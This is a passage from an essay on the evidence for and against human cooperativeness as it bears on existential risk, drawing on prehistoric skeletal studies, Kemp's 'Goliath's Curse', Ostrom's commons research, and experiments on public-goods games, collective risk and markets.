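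Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli (2013) looked instead at every skeleton more than 10,000 years old that they could find in the scientific literature. They counted more than 2,900, from over 400 sites. Only one site showed mass conflict, a cemetery about 13,000 years old at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan. Four other skeletons showed signs of violence, which looked like the results of homicide and not war, according to Scientific American's *New Study of Prehistoric Skeletons Undermines Claim That War Has Deep Evolutionary Roots*. For Jebel Sahaba, Kemp gives 24 victims among 58 skeletons, while Wismayer's magazine profile of Kemp, *Humanity's Endgame*, gives 38 among 64.

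Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of sites. In *Pinker's List*, Ferguson (2013) reviewed the 21 archaeological cases behind Pinker's figure. By Kemp's summary, three were duplicates, three had only one violent death each and one had no war deaths. Of the other 14, only one dated from the Palaeolithic, the period before about 12,000 years ago. Most of the sites in Bowles's sample are also younger than that. Archaeologists are more likely to write about a cemetery full of arrowheads than about one with no signs of violence, so a list of well-known sites will probably exaggerate the violence.

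Poor preservation, by contrast, makes violence look rarer than it was. A spear in the stomach may leave no mark on bone, many ancient skeletons are only fragments, and men who died on a raid may have lain where they fell. As a rough calculation, if we add 24 victims at Jebel Sahaba to the four other skeletons, about 1 percent of the sample shows violence. If only a third of killings leave a mark on the skeleton, the true rate would be about 3 percent, and if half of those marks were on bones that are now missing, it would be 6 percent. In *How violent was the pre-agricultural world?*, Thomson and Halstead (2023) are especially unsure how to get from observed to actual deaths, and the later version of their report, Violence Trends' *Violence Before Agriculture*, repeats the warning.

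Haas replies that the same problems affect later periods, yet wounds, weapons and fortifications clearly appear in them. This is a good argument against constant warfare in the Palaeolithic but a weaker one against occasional raids, since nomads had no villages to fortify and left far fewer skeletons. In *War Before Civilization* (1996), Lawrence Keeley complained that archaeologists had "artificially 'pacified the past'". He had twice failed to get funding to study the fortifications of early farming villages in Belgium. Those villages date from about 5000 BCE, so they are evidence against the idea that states invented war, but they don't show that war existed before farming.

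Kemp relies on a different study, which found signs of violent death in 1.3 percent of prehistoric skeletons. He concludes that the Palaeolithic was about as peaceful as the modern world, where homicide and war cause 0.9 percent of deaths. But the skeletal count must miss far more killings than the modern one. Kemp also cites a 2016 estimate of about 2 percent, which biologists derived from rates of killing in 1,024 mammal species. They found an average of only about 0.3 percent across all mammals, so their study suggests that our ancestors were violent for mammals, though ordinary for apes.

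The figures of 14 and 15 percent are probably too high for the Palaeolithic, but nobody can say by how much. The two sides agree more than the argument suggests. Scientific American's *10,000-Year-Old Massacre Does Not Bolster Claim That War Is Innate* points out that critics of the idea that war is innate have long accepted that some hunter-gatherers fought in groups 10,000 years ago. A 2002 review by the anthropologist Patricia Lambert leaves little doubt that people fought wars in many parts of North America before Europeans arrived. Homicide rates among recent foragers also vary enormously. One study found a yearly rate of 1 per 100,000 among the Batek of Malaysia and 1,018 per 100,000 among the Hiwi of Venezuela and Colombia, although invading ranchers did much of the killing among the Hiwi. Such a wide range is hard to explain by human nature alone, which gives some support to the second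 premise, that circumstances can override dispositions.

### Kemp on how rulers arose

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp tries to explain how a mostly cooperative species came to build empires and nuclear weapons. He describes Palaeolithic people as sociable nomads who traded over long distances, shared food and made decisions together. Like Cottey, who cited Hurricane Katrina, he thinks disasters still bring out this side of people. But he also thinks that everyone wants status, and that a minority, mostly men, seek it by dominating others. Kemp calls a society controlled by such people a "Goliath", a collection of hierarchies that rest on violence.

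Three conditions let would-be rulers escape the restraints that Boehm described:

- **Lootable resources.** Rulers can easily see, steal and store grain. People in Papua New Guinea began farming about as early as the Egyptians, but they grew bananas, yams and taro, which are harder to store and tax, and they never formed a state.
- **Monopolisable weapons.** Anyone can make a wooden spear, but a small group can control the supply of bronze swords.
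- **Caged land.** People can walk away from a bully on an open plain, but Egyptian farmers had desert on both sides of the Nile valley.

Kemp argues that one Goliath led to others, because a warlike city-state frightened nearby communities into accepting strong rulers and building up their own armies. Goliaths then spread because they were better at war, he told the podcast The Great Simplification. They had more people, more resistance to crowd diseases, better weapons and a greater willingness to exploit workers and land. This is an early form of the selection argument, that competition preserves whatever traits win, whether or not anyone values them. The welfare of the people inside a Goliath mattered only as far as it helped win wars.

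Kemp also compiled the start and end dates of more than 300 states over 5,000 years (324, according to The Irish Times, 2025). They lasted 326 years on average, but empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155. The risk that a state would end rose for about its first 200 years and then stayed high. Kemp thinks the risk rises because elites take more and more for themselves, compete for too few high positions and block reforms, until the state can't cope with a drought, an epidemic or an invasion.

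Inequality is harder to establish as the cause of this pattern of ageing. Kemp told The Great Simplification that a study of 48 past societies found that their inequality averaged about three-quarters of the maximum possible. If nearly all of them were that unequal, inequality can't explain why some fell centuries before others. The data are also of little use for judging existential risk, because most of these states ended without a wider social collapse and none of their endings threatened the species. In Somalia, most measures of welfare improved in the decade after the government fell in 1991. Almost everyone who lived in these millennia is also missing from the historical record, according to Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026).

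Kemp argues that the next collapse could be far worse, because states now depend on one another and own weapons that can destroy them all. He blames most of the danger on a few powerful governments and companies, driven by arms races and similar dilemmas that he calls "Goliath traps". He expects such contests to end in "self-termination" if they continue long enough, and fears that even if the world avoids this, people will be controlled through AI and mass surveillance. But he doesn't think competition is the whole problem, since oil companies that compete for customers also lobby together against climate policy.

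Kemp's main remedy is to give decisions to juries of randomly chosen citizens who hear from experts. He imagines such a jury deciding whether to hold the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, when physicists had not entirely ruled out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Kemp is almost certain it would have refused. That seems too confident. The country was still at war with Japan, and in a Gallup poll the following month, 85 percent of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. Kemp himself says that people who feel threatened become more authoritarian.

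Citizen juries could still help a lot where a company hides a danger from the public. They would help less in a race between countries, because a jury that cares mainly about its own country faces the same choice as the country's generals. Before supporting restraint, it would need some assurance that the other side was holding back too.

### The reviews

In *Messy versus Tidy* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026), the economist Paul Seabright calls the three conditions a "compelling insight" but thinks they undermine Kemp's view of human nature. Kemp says most people are reluctant to kill and need training to do it. Seabright replies that if rulers gained so much by violence, it would be startling for them to have used it only reluctantly, because natural selection tends to make us enjoy what helps us reproduce. He also complains that Kemp ignores Wrangham's evidence, and he calls Kemp's remedies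 utopian.

Kemp can answer part of this. Only a few people need to enjoy domination if grain and bronze let them command the rest, and 5,000 years of states is a short time for human nature to change. But rulers also needed soldiers, and many soldiers killed willingly. If ordinary people obey a violent ruler this readily, replacing the ruler may not be enough.

Ted Trainer, a critic on the left, accepts most of Kemp's history but calls his solutions "stunningly naive". In Resilience's *'Goliath's Curse'* (2026), Trainer argues that Kemp barely mentions capitalism and never explains how anyone could tax the rich or break up monopolies while the rich control politics. The complaint about capitalism is less convincing if Kemp is right about history, because the arms races Kemp describes began thousands of years before capitalism.

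### When kindness and hostility evolve together

Kemp treats cooperation and domination as rival parts of human nature. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles suggested that the two are more closely connected in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). They simulated small groups whose members could be altruistic or selfish toward one another, and tolerant or hostile toward outsiders. Altruists helped their group at a loss to themselves. Tolerant members could benefit from peaceful exchange with other groups, and hostile members gave up that benefit. Only members who were both altruistic and hostile would fight for the group.

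In peacetime these fighters did worse than anyone, since helping others put them at a disadvantage and they also missed the gains from trade. But when two groups went to war, the one with more fighters usually won, and its descendants replaced many of the losers. In the model, altruism and hostility could survive and spread only together, because hostility caused wars and altruism helped to win them.

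Most of the time, the simulated populations either had many altruists and frequent wars or were peaceful and made up mostly of tolerant, selfish people. Adam Smith's baker would fit well into the peaceful population, so the result supports the defenders of trade more than it supports Kropotkin.

Choi and Bowles showed only that this could have happened. Their result depends on wars being frequent and deadly enough to outweigh what altruists lose by helping others, and the skeletal evidence for such wars is disputed. If Haas and Piscitelli are right that war was almost absent until the end of the Palaeolithic, cooperation must have evolved mainly in other ways. Shared childcare is a plausible one, since human babies are helpless for years and a mother with helpers can raise more of them. People can also dislike outsiders without attacking them, and foragers who traded over 200 kilometres must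 have got on with at least some of their neighbours.

### What "fundamentally cooperative" can mean

In its weakest sense, the claim that people evolved to cooperate means that they can't live without cooperating. This is clearly true, but it is just as true of people who build weapons. The claim could also mean that most people will make sacrifices for others in their group as long as the others do their share and somebody restrains the bullies. The evidence from foragers supports this fairly well, and laboratory experiments can test it more directly. Such people would respond to better rules, as the remedy for existential risk requires, but they would also need someone to enforce those rules.

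In its strongest sense, the claim that people evolved to cooperate means that they would cooperate with everyone if competitive structures didn't stop them. None of the evolutionary explanations gives us reason to expect that. Kinship, repayment and reputation favour people we are related to or will hear about again, and selection between groups favours loyalty to one's own group. Preventing extinction would benefit all of humanity, including rivals and people not yet born, who can't return the favour. People have extended their cooperation from bands to nations of hundreds of millions, but they relied on laws, taxes and shared beliefs to do so, often under the threat of a common enemy.

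## What experiments and shared resources show about cooperation

The American biologist Garrett Hardin doubted that people would protect a shared pasture unless laws forced them to. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), he imagined herders who must each decide whether to add another animal. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow brings its owner £100 but does £150 of damage to the grazing. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, £15, so she gains £85, while the other nine lose £135 between them. If all ten add a cow, each gains £100 but loses £150. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, and Hardin expected the herders to ruin the pasture unless they divided it into private plots or the state controlled it.

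### Ostrom's villages

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described villages that had avoided the tragedy for centuries without doing either. In Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, families own their fields privately but share the high summer meadows. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they can feed over the winter. A local official fines people who break it and keeps half of each fine. The rule is easy to enforce because the villagers have to count the cows anyway to work out each family's share of the cheese.

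People in such places could gain a lot by breaking the rules. A Spanish farmer who stole irrigation water in a drought might save a whole season's crop, and the fine was small by comparison. Most farmers still obeyed, and they watched one another, so each could see that the others were obeying.

Ostrom looked for specific rules that all the successful cases shared and found none. She settled instead on eight general principles:

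1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is related to what they put in.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The people who monitor are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
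8. In larger systems, small self-governing units belong to bigger ones.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas (2009), in *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?*, checked these principles against 112 studies of forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. Eighty-three studies supported the principles and nine were negative. They took many of the studies from the library of Ostrom's research centre, which may have made the result more favourable. The principle about larger systems, which matters most for global dangers, had the weakest support. Thirty-four cases supported it and 16 went against it, while 44 supported the principle of settling disputes quickly and 2 went against it.

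Some of Ostrom's own cases were failures. Several Swiss villages that shared one meadow without common rules overgrazed it, and settlers on an irrigation scheme in Sri Lanka hardly cooperated. Ostrom thought users were most likely to adopt better rules if most of them agreed that they would be harmed without them. It also helped if a new rule would affect them all in similar ways, they cared about the distant future, information was easy to get, rules were easy to enforce, and they already trusted each other. The last condition on her list was that the group be small and stable.

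Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, add that resources are easier to govern when outsiders are easy to exclude and technology changes at a moderate pace. They admit that few places meet all the conditions they list. There are only a few leading AI developers, but their technology changes from month to month, and they can't track one another's experiments as villagers can count cows.

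Laboratory work suggests why the villagers' control over their own rules matters. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave groups of eight people a shared resource whose returns fell as they used it more. People who couldn't talk overused it even more than expected from pure self-interest. Once they could talk face to face, they used much less, although nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 percent of the maximum. In a similar game about an imaginary forest, played in rural Colombia, researchers imposed the ideal limit on some villagers, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection. Those villagers took more than others who had no limit but could discuss what to do.

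These results support the second premise of the existential-risk argument, because the same kind of people ruined or protected a resource depending on their circumstances. They also suggest that a remedy could work without changing human nature, at least where people can talk to each other and check what others do.

### When the same players meet again

Another advantage the villagers of Törbel had was that they would meet again next summer. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied the effect of repeated meetings in two computer tournaments around 1980. He invited experts to submit programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, with the payoffs from the earlier example of two firms: 3 each if both are careful, 1 each if both are hasty, and, if only one is hasty, 5 for the hasty one and 0 for the other. In the first tournament, each pair of programs played 200 rounds.

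Tit for tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. After Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, it won again, against 61 rivals. It never outscored its partner in a match, but it won overall because it did well with other cooperative programs and gave exploitative ones little to gain.

We can work out when cooperation like this is stable. Let *w* be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with this one. It is lower for impatient players and for players who may not meet again. Suppose each firm will be careful until the other is hasty, and then hasty forever. Staying careful brings

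3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *w*).

A firm that turns hasty gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*).

Care is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6. Tit for tat is a milder threat because a cheat can restore cooperation, so it needs a weight of at least two-thirds. Even a high weight makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because haste is still a firm's best reply if it expects its rival to be hasty whatever happens.

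Tit for tat also works badly after a mistake. If two players using it are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they can keep taking turns punishing each other. More forgiving strategies restore cooperation sooner, but they too work only if everyone survives the first mistake.

Cooperation that depends on punishment is weaker when the possible disaster is irreversible, because nobody can punish a firm after its haste has killed everyone. The only deterrent left is fear of the disaster, which should restrain a well-informed owner but not one who wrongly thinks the danger is negligible.

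Fear of a disaster can even encourage haste if people expect others to cause it. An owner with a weight of 0.8 would normally stay careful. But if she believes there is a 40 percent chance each year that a third party will end the game whatever she does, her weight falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and haste becomes the better choice. An owner who expects to win a permanent lead has a similar reason to ignore the future, because her rivals could never retaliate.

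### How contributions fall

Axelrod's players were programs. To test people, economists have usually used the public-goods game. In a common version, four strangers each receive 20 tokens worth real money, which they can keep or put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token while the group gains 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the contributors end up with 24 each and the free rider with 44.

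People typically start by contributing about half, far more than selfish players would. Over ten rounds or so, contributions then fall, often to a small fraction of what people started with. To find out why, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Their answers affected how much they were paid. About half of the students were conditional cooperators, people who contribute only if others do. About 30 percent were free riders, who gave nothing no matter how much the others gave.

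A minority of players who give nothing can drive down everyone else's contributions. Suppose that three of the four players always give the average of what the other three gave in the last round, and the fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 12 tokens, each sees an average of 8 and gives 8 in the next round. They then give about 5, and then less than 4. Their contributions fall by more than two-thirds in three rounds, without any pressure from a market or arms race. In Zurich the decline would have been faster, because most conditional cooperators planned to give slightly less than the others.

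### Punishment

Conditional cooperators in this game can protest only by giving less, which also hurts the people who are still contributing. In *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, written at the World Bank in 2008, Irwin therefore recommends ways to punish defectors without abandoning cooperation.

In 2002, Fehr and Gächter tested whether people cooperate more when they can punish each other. After each round, players saw what the others had given and could pay 1 token to remove 3 from any of them. They never met the same people twice, so punishers could not benefit later from punishing. More than four-fifths of the players still punished at least once. In the last of six rounds, about three-quarters of players gave 15 tokens or more, while in the version without punishment about three-quarters gave 5 or less.

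Punishment is not always so helpful. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the experiment with students in 16 cities, from Boston to Riyadh. In some places, people often punished players who had given at least as much as they had, perhaps as revenge or out of dislike for do-gooders. When they could punish each other, players in Boston and Copenhagen contributed about 18 of their 20 tokens, but players in Athens contributed fewer than 6. This antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare-dodging. Punishment seems to help most where people already agree about who deserves it.

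A much larger study found the same kind of variation within one design. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but fines cost both sides money, and the effect on final earnings ranged from a gain of 43 percent to a loss of 44 percent. The best predictor of whether punishment raised or lowered earnings was whether the players could communicate. This agrees with what Ostrom and her colleagues had found in much smaller groups, and it suggests that penalties alone may not be enough to produce cooperation.

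### Kindness or confusion

The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West argue that much of this apparent cooperation comes from confusion. In a 2013 experiment, they had some people play the public-goods game without knowing that others were involved. They put tokens into a "black box" that returned money by an unexplained formula, and they contributed about as much as people who knew that their tokens helped others. In 2016, with Claire El Mouden, Burton-Chellew and West had people play with computers, which can't benefit from kindness. The players still divided into conditional cooperators and free riders, and those who misunderstood the game gave more. On this account, contributions fall over time because people learn how to make money.

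This objection weakens the simplest reading of the experiments, that people contributed every token out of goodwill. James Andreoni estimated in 1995 that about half of the cooperation in such games came from confusion. But Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained people more thoroughly and checked that they knew how to earn the most. These players gave significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, so some of them must have cared about the humans or felt bound by a norm.

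Behaviour outside the laboratory is a better reply to the objection that contributors are confused. Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt ran a public-goods game with fishers on a Brazilian lake, and those who contributed more also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests and spent more time on patrol. Confusion about tokens seems unlikely to explain why people patrol a forest for illegal loggers.

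The games therefore support the claim that many people cooperate conditionally, but they probably overestimate how many. Even a few free riders can do harm.

### Groups that could lose everything

In ordinary public-goods games, a group that cooperates less earns less. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed a game closer to existential risk, the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group that does too little may lose everything. Six students each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. The group's target was €120, an average of €20 each. If the group reached it, the students kept whatever money they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing it all, depending on the version of the game.

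| Risk of losing everything | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| **50%** | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| **10%** | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 percent, giving up on the target made financial sense. At 90 percent, everyone would have been better off reaching it, but half of the groups still failed. Selfishness alone doesn't explain this, since a selfish player should pay the last few euros if they will save the rest of her money. Many players waited for others to give first, and by the time the danger was obvious, the gap was expensive to close.

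Later versions of the game varied players' starting money, group size and ability to communicate. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), players started with between €20 and €60, and the poorer ones gave up a larger share of what they had. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) describes groups of 3, 7 and 11 people, of which the largest succeeded least often. Some groups could exchange simple messages about their mood and whether they expected to succeed, and these groups kept contributing even when they had fallen far behind.

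Machines can also play on people's behalf. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024) models people who choose a program to contribute for them and sometimes choose a bad one. Groups in the model still reached the target more often than when people played for themselves and made mistakes round by round, because a program keeps to its plan. That is an advantage if the plan is to contribute, but the world was lucky that Stanislav Petrov could depart from the plan when he did not pass on a false warning of nuclear attack.

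All these players stood to gain from their own restraint. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* reports on a later game by Milinski's team. Players cooperated less when they had to wait several weeks for their reward than when they were paid promptly, and less still when the benefit would go to future generations. Preventing extinction would benefit both people alive now and future generations. People who expect a catastrophe in their own lifetimes have a selfish reason to act, but those who think it is a century away would have to act for the sake of future generations, which was a weaker motive in the game.

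### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid a loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 10 chips costing €0.10 each and up to 10 costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying chips, the players proposed a group target and announced how much they meant to give, but neither was binding.

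When the players knew that the threshold was 150, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe. It made no difference whether they also knew the size of the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one person had given far less than promised. In the other 20 groups, a spin of a wheel set the threshold afterwards, anywhere from 100 to 200, and all 20 suffered the catastrophe. These players proposed higher targets than the others, but they contributed only about half as much, and most gave less than they had promised.

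The collapse follows from the payoffs. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine have given 15 chips each, the last player can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips, so she pays. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who buys the chip, and she also gets €0.05 from the chip itself. An expensive chip therefore costs her €1 and brings her €0.20, although it brings the group €2. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

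This is troubling for existential risk, because nobody knows how much care would be enough to prevent a catastrophe from a new technology. But the result also depends on how much the players can lose. If the loss were more than €95 instead of €15, each extra chip in that range would be worth more than €1 to its buyer, and selfish players would have reason to keep buying after the group had passed 100. People stand to lose far more than €95 from extinction. But they still face a prisoner's dilemma if each person's restraint reduces the risk only a tiny amount, or if they don't believe the risk is real.

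Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing countries' incentives instead of relying on fear. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country could lose more by refusing to join than it saved. According to Dietz and colleagues, ozone-destroying gases had been building up faster than carbon dioxide before the agreement, and their concentration later levelled off. The agreement was easier than most because only a few companies made those gases, but it still shows that rival states can sometimes solve such a problem without a world government.

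### Sixty years of games with strangers

In *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, Mingliang Yuan and colleagues (2022) combined 511 American studies carried out between 1956 and 2017, with more than 63,000 participants, and found that cooperation in these games had risen slightly. It tended to be higher in years that followed greater wealth, more city living and even more income inequality. The rise is the opposite of what we would expect if competitive economies were making people more selfish, at least in a country as committed to markets as the United States.

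This counts against Craig Murray's claim that governments since Reagan and Thatcher have taught people to be selfish. The evidence is limited because most participants were students, who may not have changed in the same way as everyone else, and because many other things changed in America over those 60 years. To find out whether markets themselves affect how people treat each other, researchers have had to compare people who trade a lot with people who hardly trade.

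## Whether markets weaken or strengthen cooperation

In the eighteenth century Montesquieu wrote that commerce "polishes and softens barbaric ways", while Marx thought it brought out the worst in people. If Marx was right, that would be a simple reason to accept the second premise of the existential-risk argument, that competitive structures make cooperative people act uncooperatively. Economists have tested this on individuals, with mixed results.

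### Mice for money

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower people's moral values, after an experiment that offered people money to let a mouse die. The mice were surplus research animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. Of 124 people who chose alone between €10 and the mouse's life, 46 percent took the money. Others bargained in pairs, a seller who had a mouse and a buyer, over how to split €20. If they agreed, the mouse died, and if they didn't, neither earned anything. Of the 36 sellers, 72 percent accepted €10 or less. In a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers, the share was 76 percent, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*.

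Sellers in the larger market had another possible reason to sell. There were nine mice for sale and seven buyers who wanted one each, so a seller who refused might not save a mouse, because the buyer could turn to someone else. Some sellers may have cared about mice as much as ever but seen no use in refusing. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, even argue that the results support the opposite conclusion.

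Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed a different problem. The people who chose alone made one decision, while the traders played ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price that each seller would take in any round. Someone with a one-in-five chance of taking the money in each round has a nearly 90 percent chance of taking it at least once in ten rounds. Bartling and colleagues therefore varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Their participants, about 400 students in Zurich, could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India.

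| Share who would take 10 francs or less | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 41% | 69% |
| **Bargaining in a market** | 42% | 75% |

Comparing people who decided alone once with people who bargained ten times gives almost the same gap that Falk and Szech found, but nearly all of it comes from the extra rounds. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's middle price over the ten rounds instead of the lowest, the share was 57 percent both for people deciding alone and for people in the market. That is still higher than in a single round, perhaps because people who have behaved well in one round feel free to behave worse in another.

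With about 100 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points, and Bartling and colleagues don't claim that markets never erode morals. Their result also offers limited reassurance about business, because firms decide repeatedly whether to cut corners, and a single lapse may be enough to do the damage.

### Forty-five experiments at once

If a detail like the number of rounds matters this much, we can't learn much about competition in general from a single experiment. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore asked many research teams to design their own online experiments on the same question. They ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 people, randomly assigning each person to the competitive or non-competitive version of one design. In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores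 for 10p per correct answer, and those in the competitive version got another 70p if they reported a higher score than a rival. In another, people did a dull task, with or without a £10 prize for the best of 25, and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an effect of −0.086 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from one another, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If we picked one person from a competitive version and one from a non-competitive version, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52 times in 100. The plausible range for the average effect is −0.144 to −0.027, so the effect is probably real but tiny.

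The results also varied across the 45 designs by much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies from design to design with a standard deviation of 0.17, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten designs. A new experiment of this kind could plausibly produce an effect anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31. Some kinds of competition may therefore do much more harm than the average suggests, but Huber and colleagues could not tell which ones, because the features they compared explained only about 6 percent of the variation.

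One of those features was whether bad behaviour helped people win, as it did in 26 of the designs. If the second premise is right, competition should do the most harm in those designs, but Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between them and the rest. This is weak evidence against the premise, because the comparison had little statistical power and the losers missed only a small bonus, whereas a firm that loses may have to close.

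Losing a competition may affect people's behavior more than competing does. One of the 45 teams, writing in The Conversation (2023), found that the losers of its number-guessing game became more dishonest, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners didn't change. This result came from an exploratory analysis that nobody had yet repeated. Chen and Reinhart, in *Markets and Morality*, randomly assigned some workers in several countries to pay that depended on beating others. In the poorer countries, this led productive workers to give more to charity and unproductive ones to give less, but in richer countries the effect on donations was insignificant. If losing makes people behave worse, the most dangerous firm in a race may be one that is falling behind. For example, the Uber unit that switched off its car's emergency braking feared being closed down.

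### People who trade with strangers

A lifetime of regular trading may shape people more than an online experiment that lasts a few minutes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues compared societies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. They first ran the game in 15 small-scale societies. The average offer ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher where people bought and sold more.

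In 2010 the team reported further games in 15 populations and measured exposure to markets by the share of a household's calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. Again, people in populations that bought more of their food treated strangers more fairly. Henrich argues in *Do Markets Make Us Fair, Trusting, and Cooperative* that those who praise markets and those who blame them are both partly right.

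These studies don't show that markets cause fairness, since fair-minded people may attract trading partners more easily. Fairness also depends on other parts of how people live. Lamalera's whalers depend on large crews who share the catch by strict rules, which probably explains their generous offers better than market trade does.

Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) describes experiments with 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some villagers take part in the market economy and others hardly do. The market participants were more honest towards anonymous strangers and treated them the same as fellow villagers, whereas the others treated fellow villagers better. In these villages, trade seems to go with concern for a wider range of people, which people would need to protect all of humanity, but it may not go with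 more concern overall.

Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, looked for the same pattern in the folktales of 943 pre-industrial societies, using a catalogue of 2,564 motifs, each a short summary of a story or image. Enke counted how many of 30 ideas related to trade or money appeared in each society's tales, and did the same for moral ideas. Societies that scored one standard deviation higher on markets scored 0.29 higher on cooperation and helping, 0.41 higher on trust and 0.40 higher on universal values such as fairness, as opposed to group values such as obedience. The pattern also held among neighbouring societies less than 100 kilometres apart.

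To test whether markets caused the morals, Enke used two geographic features that encourage trade: closeness to ancient trade routes, and variety in the local vegetation, which gives neighbours different goods to exchange. Societies where geography favoured trade also told more moral tales. For this to show that markets shape morals, geography must affect morals only through markets. That is doubtful for the trade routes, because merchants carried religions as well as goods, and Enke's measure of the routes comes from research on how trade spread Islam. The results for universal values are also three to four times as large when Enke relies on geography, which may mean that something besides markets affects those values. However, he gets similar results using vegetation alone.

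A more basic problem is that the method counts words regardless of what happens in the story. A tale in which a trader cheats a generous man raises the scores for both trade and generosity.

### Firms that compete for survival

Many traders face little pressure to outdo anyone, but competition between firms does create such pressure. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele studied its effect on trust in *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (2018). They expected competition to favour firms whose employees help one another, a modern case of cultural selection between groups. They measured trust with a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful".

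Among 614 American workers, the share who trusted others was about 1.9 percentage points higher for every extra ten percent of an industry's sales made by firms outside its 50 largest. Trusting people might prefer such industries, so Francois and colleagues also studied changes in state banking law. American states used to keep out banks from other states, and they dropped these rules at different times, mostly in the 1980s. Banks then competed harder and credit became easier to get, so more new firms opened and more old ones closed. Trust hardly changed for three years and then began to rise. Francois and colleagues estimate that the reform raised the share of trusting people by 1.6 percentage points every year.

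Over a decade that would come to 16 points, which is surprisingly large for an effect of banking rules. Easier credit may also have made people better off, and richer people tend to be more trusting. The German data help separate the effect of competition from that of income. Francois and colleagues tracked 6,447 workers over five-year periods and found that those who moved to more competitive industries became more trusting, even though they earned no more. Trust rose by about 4.5 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in competition on a scale from 0 to 1.

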